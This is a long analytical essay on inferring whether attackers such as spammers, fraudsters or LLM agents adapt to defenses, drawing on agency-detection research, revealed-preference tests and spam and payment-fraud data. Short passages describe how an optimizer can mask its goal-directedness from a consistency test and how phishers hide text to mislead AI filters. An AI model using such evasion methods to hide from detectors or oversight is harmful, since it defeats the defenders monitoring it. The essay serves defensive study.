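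A wrong entry in the table can distort the result more. If the error is a common one, many scripts will include a fallback for it, and the chance that a script's change fits might be 0.2 instead of 0.02. The probability that the intruder is an LLM agent is then 28%. A defender should therefore give most weight to corrections of failures that no script's author could have foreseen. Seeing the same failure corrected again adds little evidence. If the intruder corrects the same error the next day, applying the table's original chances a second time would raise the probability of an LLM agent to 99%, but a script with the right fallback would also have corrected the error both times.

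Finally, the list of explanations may be incomplete. A person who pastes error messages into a chatbot and an ordinary program that searches for commands that work would each need a separate column. Bayes' rule distributes 100% of the probability among the columns in the table, even if the true explanation isn't one of them.

### Calculating whether a goal explains the behavior

The chances in the table were guesses, but *Agents and Devices* shows how an observer can calculate such chances from a precise description of each hypothesis, at least in a very simple world. In that world, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The observer starts with a probability of one half that the triangle is a device and one half that it is an agent.

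A device follows a table that gives its next move for each combination of what is in front of it and which way it last moved. With six kinds of cell and four directions, there are 24 combinations and so 4²⁴ possible tables. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and takes a shortest route there. Both occasionally make a wrong move. The observer calculates the probability of the recorded path if the triangle is a device, averaging over all the tables, and if it is an agent, averaging over the goals, and then compares the two probabilities.

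When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent hypothesis made its path about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis did. The agent hypothesis was also favored when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because the route was hard and few reaction tables would have led there. Running in circles and following walls were classified as device behavior. A rule for turning at walls describes a wall-follower's path more simply than a desire to avoid walls does.

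In another result, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to another. The path was clearly an agent's if the observer allowed for changes of goal, but otherwise a device explained it better. A fraudster who moves from stolen cards to gift vouchers halfway through a campaign might likewise look mechanical to a defender whose model allows only one goal.

In the other, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, and the calculation gave a probability of 92% that it was a device. Neither hypothesis fitted the path well, but their probabilities had to add up to 100%. A third hypothesis, that each of the four moves is equally likely at every step, would have made the path about 20 times as probable as the device hypothesis did.

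Kenton and colleagues also point out that if a system has only a few possible behaviors, describing its goal is no shorter than describing its behavior. For example, if a card thief can only retry or give up after a decline, "always retries" is already as short as "wants to find a valid card". They add that the method uses only what the system did, so it may classify something, like the rock that blocks a pipe, as an agent because it happened to do the best thing. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems (2024)* notes that the original tests covered only small grids, and tries a related method in more complex environments.

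The calculation measures structure in the order of the moves and ignores their timing. It could help to separate an optimizer from a simple script, but it does not include a person as a possible adversary.

### Changing the consequences

Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem of accidental successes by turning their counterfactual definition of an agent into an experimental procedure for finding agents. The observer lists the relevant variables, changes the rule that governs one of them, and records whether the rule for a second variable changes in response while holding the remaining rules fixed.

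The procedure distinguishes between changing a single outcome and changing the rule that produces outcomes. The mouse in the example will go right as usual if the cheese is on the left just once, because it can't know about the change. If the cheese is usually on the left over many trials, the mouse can learn this and change its habits. Similarly, a mail provider that blocks one message by hand has hardly tested the spammer. It has to keep a new rule in place long enough for the spammer to notice and react. Spammers who wait months for an update to their sending software would appear not to adapt in a two-week experiment.

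The procedure can also distinguish a goal from a means. In the mouse example, the observer arranges things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in how slippery the ice is, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. A defender could similarly shut down the shop that a spam message links to. If the sender then stops reacting to new filter rules, delivery was a means to sales. If the sender keeps reacting, they may be paid per delivered message, or they may not have noticed that the shop is gone.

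Under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change, the procedure provably identifies who decides what. Real attackers will violate some of these assumptions, which can lead to errors. For example, if the list of variables omits the one where a decision happens, the procedure attributes the decision to whatever that variable directly influences. A defender who records only the mail from a botnet may conclude that the bots make the decisions, when a person is rewriting their template.

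Second, the procedure can merge agents that share a goal. In an example with a human and a robot assistant, it assigns all the decisions to one agent. A fraudster and an LLM agent working for them are a similar pair. The procedure could show that the pair is optimizing, but not which of them chose a particular action.

The definition also needs care with AI systems. Kenton and colleagues argue that a trained program with a frozen policy is generally not an agent, because it won't adapt to new consequences, but that the training process is an agent. An LLM agent is a less clear case. Its weights stay the same during an attack, but it reads the result of each action and can respond if the results change. *Agents and Devices* takes a more generous view of frozen programs. Its example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead, and it notes that "it wants to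 win" describes this network far more simply than a list of its weights does.

Such disagreements have led some researchers to doubt that the question has a single right answer. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. *Formalising the intentional stance 2 (2025)* questions whether agents can be separated from non-agents even in principle, since there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent. This is less of a problem for a defender than it may seem, because there is a fact about whether an intruder's software called a language model between one command and the next, even if calling that software an agent may be a matter of choice.

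### Testing for a consistent goal

An observer who can make an opponent's options easier or harder can apply a more exact test, taken from the study of shoppers. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat worked out how to tell whether a list of purchases could have come from someone maximizing a fixed utility function, a numerical ranking of everything they could buy. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) applies his theorem to an enemy radar to test whether it is "cognitive", meaning that it adjusts its settings to maximize some utility.

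In one version of the problem, the observer flies several drones and the radar divides its time between them. On each occasion k, the observer's maneuvers determine the probe αₖ, which is a list of costs, one for each drone. The radar's response βₖ is the fraction of its time that it gives to each drone. A drone's cost is the precision with which the radar's tracking software predicts its location, so a drone that maneuvers more sharply has a lower cost because it is harder to predict. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, justifies the budget by a limit on the average precision that the radar can achieve across all the drones. The observer can set this limit to 1 without affecting the result.

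By Afriat's theorem, the responses are consistent with maximizing a utility that increases with the time given to any drone exactly when there are numbers φₖ and λₖ, with every λₖ above zero, such that for every pair of occasions k and s

φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖ αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ)

Here φₖ is the utility of response k, and λₖ is the utility of a little extra budget on that occasion. The product αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ) is how much more budget response s would have used than response k on occasion k. If it is negative, s would have used less budget but the radar still chose k, so s must have a lower utility than k. Otherwise the radar would have done better to choose s and use the leftover budget for more tracking.

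This reasoning requires the budget to be binding, meaning the radar always uses all of it. If the radar held some back, its reasons for rejecting an option that used less of the budget might be unrelated to how it ranks that option against the one it chose.

Two probes are enough to show a violation. First the drones cost (1, 2), and the radar responds with (0, 0.5), giving half its time to the second drone and none to the first. This costs 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole budget. Then the costs change to (2, 1), and the radar responds with (0.5, 0), again spending the whole budget. At the first costs, the response (0.5, 0) would have used only half the budget, so (0, 0.5) must have the higher utility. At the second costs, (0, 0.5) would have used only half the budget, so (0.5, 0) must have the higher utility. Afriat's inequalities contain the same contradiction:

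φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − 0.5λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ − 0.5λ₂

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λs are positive. No fixed utility function of the required kind explains why the radar put everything into the more expensive drone each time. With more probes, the contradiction may involve a longer cycle of responses, and a standard optimization program can check all the inequalities at once.

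For a spammer, the costs might be the number of attempts needed to deliver one message to each of two mail providers, which the providers can change by making their filters stricter or more lenient. The response is the number of messages delivered to each provider, and the budget is the number of attempts the spammer's machines can make in a day. Spammers may well leave machines idle to avoid attention, in which case they don't use the whole budget. The capacity of an unknown botnet is also much harder to estimate than a radar's physical limits.

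A test with only a few probes is also unlikely to detect a responder that has no goal. Suppose the radar in the example divides its budget at random, with every division equally likely. It fails only if it spends more than two-thirds of the budget on the more expensive drone both times. The chance of this is 1/9, so the radar passes 89% of the time. If the observer runs each probe five times, the radar passes about 25% of the time, and with ten runs of each probe, about 3%.

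The test is easier to pass when there are more options. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budgets in which about 82% of possible choices pass with two goods and about 95% with three. They prove that, if the number of budgets is fixed and relative prices continue to vary enough, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. An attacker who can choose among hundreds of targets and templates would therefore pass almost whatever they did, unless the defender used many probes.

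Economists have long compared their data with random choice, an idea that *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis (2022)* traces to work by Becker in 1962 and Bronars in 1987. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT (2023)* applied a revealed preference test to a language model, using budgets varied enough that 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed.

Passing even a powerful test shows only that the attacker's responses are consistent with maximizing a utility function. A script that always spends half its budget on each drone passes no matter how many probes are used. Its responses are the same as those of a maximizer whose utility is the product of the times it gives the two drones, although the script contains no utility function and compares no options. Andrews (2026) also emphasizes in *Revealed Rationality* that many different utility functions may fit the same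 data. A pass is therefore weak evidence about what the attacker is trying to achieve.

Consistency also doesn't distinguish people from AI. The usual measure is an index that equals 1 when all choices are consistent and would be 0.5 for the two-probe violation above. According to Andrews, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in the 2023 experiments, higher than human subjects averaged in comparable experiments. The fixed half-and-half script would score 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* warns that results for language models vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject, and advises against treating them as evidence of a stable utility function.

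Failing the test doesn't rule out an optimizer either. An attacker who is still learning may send everything to the stricter mail provider for a day to find out how its filter works. This counts as a mistake under the test, which is based on the assumption that each response is already the best one for a fixed goal. A hidden optimizer that is still adapting is therefore likely to fail, and an attacker who changes goals may fail too.

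Krishnamurthy also gives a test for noisy observations, which finds the smallest adjustment that would make the inequalities hold and checks whether noise could plausibly explain it. The observer assumes that the radar is a maximizer and rejects this only if the adjustment is too large. The test guarantees a limit on how often the observer will reject a true maximizer, but not on how often the observer will accept something else as one. This puts the burden of proof on the wrong side for a defender who wants to prove that a hidden optimizer exists, because the observer will usually fail to reject the assumption when the data are very noisy. Krishnamurthy suggests adjusting the probes step by step to reduce these false acceptances. This requires simulating or repeating the experiment many times, and the search may stop at probes that are better than similar ones but not the best overall.

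A maximizer that knows about the test can also blur it by choosing slightly worse responses that only just satisfy the inequalities, as Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021) show in *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?*

### How population selection imitates learning

A radar is a single responder, but spam and fraud usually reach a defender from many senders at once. Suppose that 99% of senders use template A, which gets past a filter 10% of the time, and 1% use template B, which gets past it 50% of the time. Nobody ever edits a message. After each round, the senders whose mail the filter caught leave, and newcomers replace them, with templates in the same proportions as among the survivors. The ratio of B to A then grows by a factor of 0.5/0.1 = 5 per round:

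1/99 → 5/99 → 25/99 → 125/99 → 625/99

B's share of all senders rises from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56% and finally 86%. The proportion of mail that gets through rises from about 10% to 45%. To the receiver, this looks like a learning curve, with a slow start, rapid improvement and a leveling-off.

A single program could also send all the mail and, after each round, multiply each template's share by its delivery rate, then rescale the shares to add up to 100%. This program would be a hidden optimizer, because it uses results to choose its next actions. It would produce exactly the same shares as the population in which no sender learned anything, so no analysis of those shares could distinguish the two.

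More generally, if the defender doesn't know how often each template survives, any sequence of shares for two existing templates is compatible with selection, because some ratio of survival rates will produce each step. Knowing the survival rates lets the defender calculate the shares that selection would produce. With a known ratio of 5, a jump from 1% to 56% in one round could not come from the filter alone, because it would need a ratio of 125.

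A new template is better evidence, because selection alone can only change the shares of existing templates. However, random rewording can produce new templates, and selection can then spread the ones that work. If a successful template arose this way, the defender should expect to find many failed variants of it. Their absence suggests a more directed change, unless the sender tested the variants on a private copy of the filter, as Cutwail's customers could.

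Speed doesn't settle the matter either. Four rounds may take a year if each sender is a person with a business to wind up, or an afternoon if the senders are fake accounts that a program creates by the thousand. Total volume is a better clue. Without replacement, a million senders in the example would shrink to 724 after four rounds, so a shift towards B with no drop in volume means that someone is supplying new senders. If those suppliers choose B because they have seen it work, then the suppliers in the market for spam tools are learning, even though the individual senders are not.

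An experiment that changes the consequences for the whole population has the same weakness. If the defender altered the filter so that A survived 50% of the time and B only 10%, A would recover. The population together with its replacement process could therefore count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, much as a thermostat does together with its designers. This is reasonable for their purposes, since they want to include the process that creates a system.

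To learn whether individual senders adapt, a defender needs to follow each one through several rounds and record which template they used each time and whether it got through. Under pure selection, the senders who remain never change their template. If 30% of them switch after a failure and 30% also switch after a success, they are varying their messages or following a fixed rotation. If 30% switch after a failure and only 5% after a success, their behavior probably depends on feedback. The defender can strengthen this comparison by blocking some messages at random, so that which senders fail doesn't depend on the template they started with. A script with a prepared fallback would show the same difference, so the defender also needs to examine how well each change fits the failure that preceded it.

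These histories are only as reliable as the links between accounts. If a spammer loses an account and returns under a new name with a better template, failing to link the two accounts makes it look as though one sender quit and another arrived, so adaptation is mistaken for selection. Shared payment details, hosting or device characteristics can connect the accounts. The opposite error occurs when an account is sold, because the new owner's different template looks like adaptation by the original owner.

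Sometimes the right unit to study is a controller behind many accounts rather than the individual account. In the Storm botnet, operators sent message templates to thousands of infected computers, which made no decisions themselves. If machines whose messages have never been blocked switch templates at the same moment as machines whose messages have been, a single controller is probably choosing for all of them.

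## Spam: how quickly senders have reacted to filters

Researchers can rarely follow individual spammers over several years, so most long-run studies follow techniques instead. For *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Calton Pu and Steve Webb ran SpamAssassin over an archive of about 39,000 messages a month and plotted how often each of 495 tests matched. Each test detects one technique, such as a forged date or a disguised word. Pu and Webb called it extinction when a technique's use fell to or near zero, and co-existence when spammers still used a technique steadily at the end of the study even though the filter could detect it.

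In *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 messages that reached two mail systems, mostly in South Africa, between July 2003 and August 2007.

| | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 48% | 51% |
| Co-existence | 13% | 31% |
| Erratic or mixed | 39% | 18% |

The agreement on extinction may be partly luck. Pu and Webb had not published their sorting rules, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, and they used a newer SpamAssassin with many different tests. Their rules count a technique as extinct if it is missing from the final month, unless its use fluctuated a lot. An average month had about 3,400 messages, so a technique that spammers steadily use in one of every 5,000 messages has an even chance of being missing from that month. But a technique that fell from 9% of spam to 0.1% would count as co-existing if it appeared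 every month.

A researcher also needs to know when filters started to detect each spam technique, because even a perfect count of the techniques that disappeared wouldn't show why they disappeared or how long that took.

### Six filters and twelve years of spam

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), used old copies of SpamAssassin to get those dates. They ran six releases, from 2002 to 2009, over the same 2,223,353 messages from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter had collected at trap addresses since 1998. They switched off the blacklist checks because they could not reconstruct what the blacklists had contained years earlier. For each message, they recorded which release had the most rules that matched it.

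Each release except the oldest, which had no predecessor to be compared with, did best on spam from the year before it came out. Release 3.2.0, which Calais Guerra and colleagues date to January 2007, was the best match for over 65% of the spam from 2006 but for under 30% of the spam from 2007. They infer that spammers start to drop their old tactics as soon as a new release detects them.

This pattern could appear even if no spammer reacted to the filter. SpamAssassin's developers write rules for the spam they are seeing, and according to the same paper they mainly covered kinds that made up at least 10% of the total. A new release would therefore fit the previous year's spam best, because the most common kinds in one year are likely to be less common later.

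The second explanation is that the archive's sources changed. Its volume rose sharply in 2006. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) reports Guenter's explanation that one trap accepted mail to any name at its domain and received ever larger amounts of spam, mostly duplicates, until he disabled it after 2006. Suppose, for illustration, that this trap supplied 60% of the 2006 messages, and that release 3.2.0 was the best match for 90% of those but only 28% of all other spam. The release's share for 2006 would be 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.28, or 65%. In 2007, without the trap, it would fall to 28% even if no spammer had changed anything. Recalculating the shares without that trap, or counting each duplicate once, would show how much of the drop is real.

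Calais Guerra and colleagues also compared how common individual techniques were before and after a release began to detect them:

| Technique | Detected from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly forged Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Message in HTML only | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
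| Sender's machine named like a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

The first two are easy mistakes to fix, and spammers almost stopped making them. The last is probably a side effect of the move to botnets, since infected home computers often have names of that kind. Among the techniques the paper lists as co-existing, the largest increase, from 2% to 11%, was for a rule that, judging by its name, marks messages with almost no known spam phrases. If so, the increase is a sign that spammers were avoiding the other rules, and "co-existing" is a misleading label.

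These averages cover years, so they don't date a change very precisely, and in one case the dates count against the proposed cause. Pu and Webb found that spammers increasingly used HTML tricks to disguise words during 2003, then gradually used them less from the end of that year. They suggested that filters had made the tricks useless. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules against these tricks first appeared in release 3.0.0, in 2004, and took this as support for that explanation. They date the release to June, while SpamAssassin's developers date it to mid-September. On either date, the decline began at least five months before the release. Spammers may have been reacting to a different filter, as they did when they developed hash-busters against AOL's.

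The evidence that many spammers did not react is stronger. Calais Guerra and colleagues grouped the messages by which releases caught them. The three oldest releases missed nearly all of one group, while the two newest caught at least 99% of it. This group still made up almost half of the spam in the archive in early 2010, about three years after release 3.2.0 began to catch it. Another 20% or so was "classical" spam that even older releases mostly caught. So roughly two-thirds of the spam was of kinds that a free public filter had been able to catch for years.

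The paper attributes this to several generations of spam circulating at once, some sent by early adopters of new techniques and some by people with old bulk-mail software. This would also explain an earlier result it summarizes, from T. Sullivan's *The myth of spam volatility* (2004). Sullivan reduced the SpamAssassin results for 2,500 messages to two combined measures. The one that stayed constant over time held 70% of the information and the one that changed held 16%, so Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly. Slow change in such a mixture might not involve learning, because population selection can also produce it. Brunton's *Spam*, a history of the subject, describes how the early spammers left after filters arrived and were replaced by more sophisticated criminals.

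### Why one public rule lasted

Developer Justin Mason's history of the 2004 SpamAssassin rule MIME_BOUND_DD_DIGITS, posted on jmason.ie, avoids the problem of yearly averages because it counts hits in two-hour steps. The rule matched 17.46% of the developers' spam collection and no legitimate messages, so a quick reaction by spammers would have been easy to see, but hits did not drop sharply when the rule was published in May or released in September.

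The last month of the record, May 2005, also shows why it helps to plot the number of hits as well as their share of all spam. Total spam volume jumped for about a week, which Mason thought came from a worm called Sober.Q. If the worm's messages did not use the format, the share of spam that hit the rule would have fallen sharply that week without any spammer abandoning the format.

Mason's two explanations, pirated sending software and a lack of incentive to beat SpamAssassin rather than AOL, lead to different predictions. If pirated software was the obstacle, spammers with a licensed copy should have abandoned the format within days of an update, and the others should have kept it until they replaced the program. Overall use of the format would then decline slowly, even though each spammer switched abruptly. If spammers lacked an incentive, the same ones who ignored SpamAssassin should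 have reacted quickly to AOL, and the hash-busters are some evidence that they did.

Under either explanation, a slow response is poor evidence that nobody is optimizing. A spammer who wants sales has little reason to get past a filter that protects 2% of potential customers, because even defeating it completely would reach at most about 2% more people. To use slowness as evidence, a defender would have to show that the spammer knew about the filter, could change the message and would gain by changing it.

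Mason's rule also tested only the format of messages, which the software determines. A user can rewrite the text without waiting for a software update. If the rules that Wilton described were mainly about text, this may be why they lost most of their effect within a day, but nothing in the wiki discussion confirms this.

By 2010, some spammers were clearly targeting SpamAssassin, because Cutwail's operators had built a copy of it into their control servers. Stone-Gross and colleagues cite an estimate that Cutwail sent 46.5% of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. This is hard to reconcile with the archive, where SpamAssassin's content rules could catch most of the spam of early 2010. Perhaps many customers didn't adjust a template after seeing its SpamAssassin score, or the trap addresses received an unusual selection of spam.

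### Fast blacklists and changing domains

Filters can also use blacklists to block a message because of the machine that sent it or the website it links to. Blacklists respond to spam much faster than releases of new rules. Stone-Gross and colleagues found that 12.8% of Cutwail's bots were on at least one blacklist within an hour of coming online, 46.4% within three hours and about 90% within 18 hours. Each bot regularly looked itself up on several blacklists and reported the result to its control server, so the operators learned almost immediately when it was listed.

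*Spamcraft*, a second study of the Storm botnet by Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues, examined how spammers dealt with blacklisted websites. From November 2007 to November 2008, the researchers' program regularly asked the botnet for work and saved the instructions it received. The main pharmacy campaign went through 557 website domains. On average, a domain appeared on one blacklist 18 minutes after its first use in spam, and half were on that list before the program had seen them in use. The spammers generally abandoned domains relatively soon after they were blacklisted.

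Spammers used the average domain for 5.6 days, almost all of that time after it was blacklisted. They had registered domains in large batches, an average of 21 days before using them, so they had replacements ready. They could have watched the blacklist and switched when sales fell, or changed domains every few days regardless. The averages don't distinguish these explanations, because the average domain was blacklisted at nearly the same time as it was first used. But the delay between first use and blacklisting varied a lot between domains, which allows a better test. If the spammers were reacting to the blacklist, domains that took longer to be blacklisted should have stayed in use longer.

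At the start of 2008, the spammers also stopped using .cn domains, shortened the time between registration and use, and kept each domain for longer. A person probably made these changes, since they affected several habits at once. The reason could have been blacklisting or, equally, the price of .cn domains or a new supplier.

*Spamcraft* also shows that counting versions is a misleading way to measure how often spammers tune their messages. Storm's pharmacy campaign used 69,902 different templates in 241 days, but the part of the message that people read had only ten versions. Over 99% of the differences in the templates' headers came from a partly fixed message ID whose last digits kept increasing to imitate a timestamp. Kreibich and colleagues concluded that template changes mostly made up for features missing from Storm's template language. Nearly half of all campaigns used a single template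 throughout.

Better evidence of optimization came from nine campaigns that each went to less than a tenth as many addresses as any of the others. Kreibich and colleagues believe these campaigns tested whether a message would pass the filters, partly because all nine used a slot in the botnet's numbering system that no other campaign used. The botnet's instructions show that the tests probably happened, but not whether the operator changed anything in response.

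### AI-written spam and the claim of A/B testing

The best-known study of AI in spam has the same gap between variation and tested variation. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often attackers now use language models to write malicious email. Its researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda, studied emails from February 2022 to April 2025, supplied by Barracuda. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* reports that by April 2025, AI had generated 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to request a payment.

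Nobody can know for certain who or what wrote a particular email, so the researchers needed a way to measure their detectors' errors. They assumed that people had written nearly all the emails sent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Any such email that a detector flags as AI-written is then a false positive. They also tested the detectors on emails that they had generated with language models themselves. With both error rates, a simple calculation gives the share of AI text:

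AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

For example, if a detector flagged 5% of the old emails, 90% of known AI text and 48% of recent spam, the estimated share of recent spam written by AI would be (0.48 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 51%.

The estimates assume that the false positive rate stays the same, but people's own writing may have changed since 2022, for instance because they copy phrases from AI-written emails. If the false positive rate for recent human-written emails were 15%, the estimate for spam would fall only to 44%. For business email compromise, the same detector would have to flag about 17% of emails to give an estimate of 14%, and the higher false positive rate would reduce that estimate to less than 3%. The real study relied on its most precise detector, so its error is probably smaller, but its estimate for spam is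 more reliable than its estimate for business email compromise.

Both figures describe who or what wrote the text, not whether an AI chose the targets, read the results or decided what to send next. The increase took more than two years, and nothing links it to a change in a filter, so it is evidence of how quickly criminals adopted a new tool, not of how quickly they respond to a defense.

Barracuda wrote that attackers "appear to be using AI to test wording variations" to see which ones get past defenses and attract more clicks, and compared this to A/B testing. As evidence, it shows two spam emails that seem to be reworded versions of each other. Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, a university news item, omits the "appear" and states that attackers "use A/B testing to optimize scam variations". The paper's abstract makes a weaker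 claim than either, that attackers use language models to polish their emails and produce several versions of the same message.

An A/B test involves sending several versions, comparing the results, and then sending more of the version that did better. Neither Barracuda nor Wang reports that any version became more or less common because of its results. The reworded emails are therefore evidence only of variation, which a spammer could want because identical copies are easy to block. Storm was already varying its emails with word lists in 2007.

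The study's other findings suggest that attackers had changed little besides the language. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than those written by people, but conveyed no more urgency. Hao told Wang that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails rather than change their strategies.

A/B testing by spammers is still quite plausible, because it takes few resources. Suppose one version of a message gets 1 click per 1,000 emails and another gets 1.5. By a standard calculation, a spammer who sends about 80,000 copies of each has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Phishers also get better feedback than most spammers, since they run the website that victims visit and can count the visits.

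A defender could look for the second half of the test by tracking the versions over time. If a spammer first sends five versions in equal numbers, and one gets through twice as often as the others, that version should soon make up more of the mail. If its share grows no more than the others' shares, the versions are probably only for variety. The defender would need to see all the mail, though. Barracuda's data contained only emails it had detected, so a version that beat the filter would disappear from the data just when the spammer was sending more of it, and could look like one the spammer had dropped.

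Researchers can also collect the attacks' results. In *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks*, van der Heijden and Allodi (2019) worked with a European financial company with more than 8 million customers. Fake copies of the company's website often loaded images or forms from the real one, so the company could count visits to the copies. After cleaning the data, they had about 81,000 phishing emails that customers had reported in 2018. They related the emails' persuasive techniques to the number of visits to predict which attacks would succeed, so that the company could deal with those first. They could match visit counts to only 39 entries, partly because the company had kept the counts only since late July. With more matches, the same method could show whether phishers sent more of the wordings that had brought more visits.

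### Phishing and filters in 2026

More recent reports describe further variation and some techniques clearly aimed at filters. According to OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), Barracuda found over a million phishing emails that contained harmless text hidden from the reader. Only a program would read that text, so someone must have added it to mislead a filter. The current senders may have copied this method rather than found out by experiment that it works, since spammers were already diluting their messages with extra words in the 2000s, when Bayesian filters became common. Language models have helped attackers send such emails on a larger scale, according to the OECD entry, which is itself an AI-generated summary.

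Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that attached files often have unique fingerprints even when they do the same thing, which makes lists of known files less useful. It also reports that 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 were conversational, with no link or attachment, only a request to reply or carry out a routine task. A blacklist of websites can't catch these emails. Criminals may have chosen them for that reason, or because a convincing request for a bank transfer is profitable regardless of filters.

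Personalized phishing is easy to mistake for adaptation because each message fits its target. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on 7,700 people. A program searched the web for each person's email address and wrote a message based on what it found. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, whether a person or a language model had written the generic version. The improvement came from information about the target, and the program didn't need to learn from whether earlier messages had worked. To identify adaptation, an observer would therefore need to see whether later messages changed after earlier ones failed.

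Language models can help defenders as well as attackers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), fully automated phishing emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same rate as emails written by human experts. In the same study, a language model checked a set of 381 emails and detected 97.25% of the phishing without flagging any legitimate email. The test emails were fixed, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do once attackers started testing their messages against it.

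Some filters now change continuously. Cloudflare, which runs an email security service, uses language models to find new wordings in malicious sales emails and feeds them into a smaller, faster detection model, without waiting for many users to report missed messages. Frequent updates may shorten the time each wording remains useful, but they also make the spammers' response latency harder to measure. Mason had two dates to check for a reaction, but if a filter changes every day, almost any change in the spam will come within a few hours of some update. To measure the latency, a provider would have to record every update and delay some of them for a randomly chosen group of domains, to see whether the spam sent to those domains changed later.

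## Fraud and online prices: reactions to dated changes

Payment fraud has two advantages over spam for studying how attackers adapt. Regulators and card companies introduce many defenses on known dates, and every successful fraud has an amount in euros, so an observer doesn't have to guess whether an attack achieved anything. But banks, shops and payment companies rarely publish their detailed records, since criminals could use them too. Even Tax and colleagues, who worked at Booking.com, wrote that there was limited insight into how fraudsters respond to defenses and adapt their attacks.

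The loss amounts also arrive late. A shop often learns of a fraud through a chargeback, in which the cardholder disputes a payment and the bank takes the money back from the shop. If that takes three weeks, the thieves may already have changed methods before the shop sees the loss. Tax and colleagues report that the rules investigators add can stop working soon afterward, but don't say how soon.

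The public figures are mostly totals for a year or half-year, so they can show fraud moving from one kind of payment to another, but not a reaction that took days.

### Chip cards and strong authentication

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code each time, which makes duplicates much harder to use. According to the European Central Bank's *Report on card fraud in 2020 and 2021*, counterfeit-card fraud at shops and cash machines fell by 37% in 2020 and 42% in 2021, as industry standards spread around the world. That is a fall of 63% over the two years, though the pandemic probably contributed by keeping people at home.

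A thief who pays online needs only the card's details, and such payments made up 80% of card fraud by 2019 (ECB, 2021). The amounts for that year don't support the simple explanation that chips drove thieves online. Applying the reported percentages to the €1.87 billion total from a later ECB release, fraud rose by about €62 million online and €6 million in shops, and fell by about €6 million at cash machines. Even if every thief who gave up on cash machines had stolen the same amount online, that would explain only a tenth of the online increase. The rest could have come from newcomers or from the growth of online shopping. However, much of the move online happened before 2019, and its causes can't be inferred from these figures.

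Strong customer authentication has a clearer date, as payment companies introduced it across the European market ahead of a deadline of 31 December 2020. Customers have to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a phone. For an online payment, the resulting code works only for one amount and one recipient. In 2021 the value of online card fraud fell by 12%. The ECB found a strong decline at shops inside SEPA, the European payments area, but an increase at shops outside it, where the rules did not necessarily apply.

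Population selection alone wouldn't produce that increase. If thieves who specialized in European shops had given up while others carried on as before, the share of fraud outside SEPA would have grown but the amount would have stayed the same. The additional fraud may have come from thieves who moved there, from newcomers, or from thieves already active there who benefited when foreign purchases recovered after the first year of the pandemic. Annual totals can't separate these explanations.

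The latest official figures are in the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB). They cover 2022 to 2024 and most of the European Economic Area (EEA), where strong authentication is compulsory unless an exemption applies. The fraud rate for card payments to recipients outside the EEA was about 17 times the rate for domestic ones. In its press release, the EBA (2025) presents this as evidence that authentication works.

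Authentication probably explains only part of the gap. In 2024, unauthenticated card payments had twice the fraud rate of authenticated ones inside the EEA and three times their rate outside it. These ratios may understate the protection authentication gives, because payment companies tend to ask for it when a payment looks risky. Much of the 17-fold difference may come from thieves adapting by deliberately using stolen European card numbers at less protected shops, or from what people buy abroad, which would not be adaptation.

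The report also suggests that fraudsters may be targeting exempted payments, because most kinds of exempted online card payment had a fraud rate above the 0.033% average for cards. However, that average includes payments in shops, where fraud is rare. The average for online card payments alone was 0.091%, and payments exempted after a risk analysis, the most common exemption, had a rate of 0.08% to 0.09%, so fraudsters did not obviously favor this exemption. But payment companies had judged these payments to be low-risk, so a near-average rate could mean that some thieves had learned to make their payments look low-risk, or that the risk analysis was poor.

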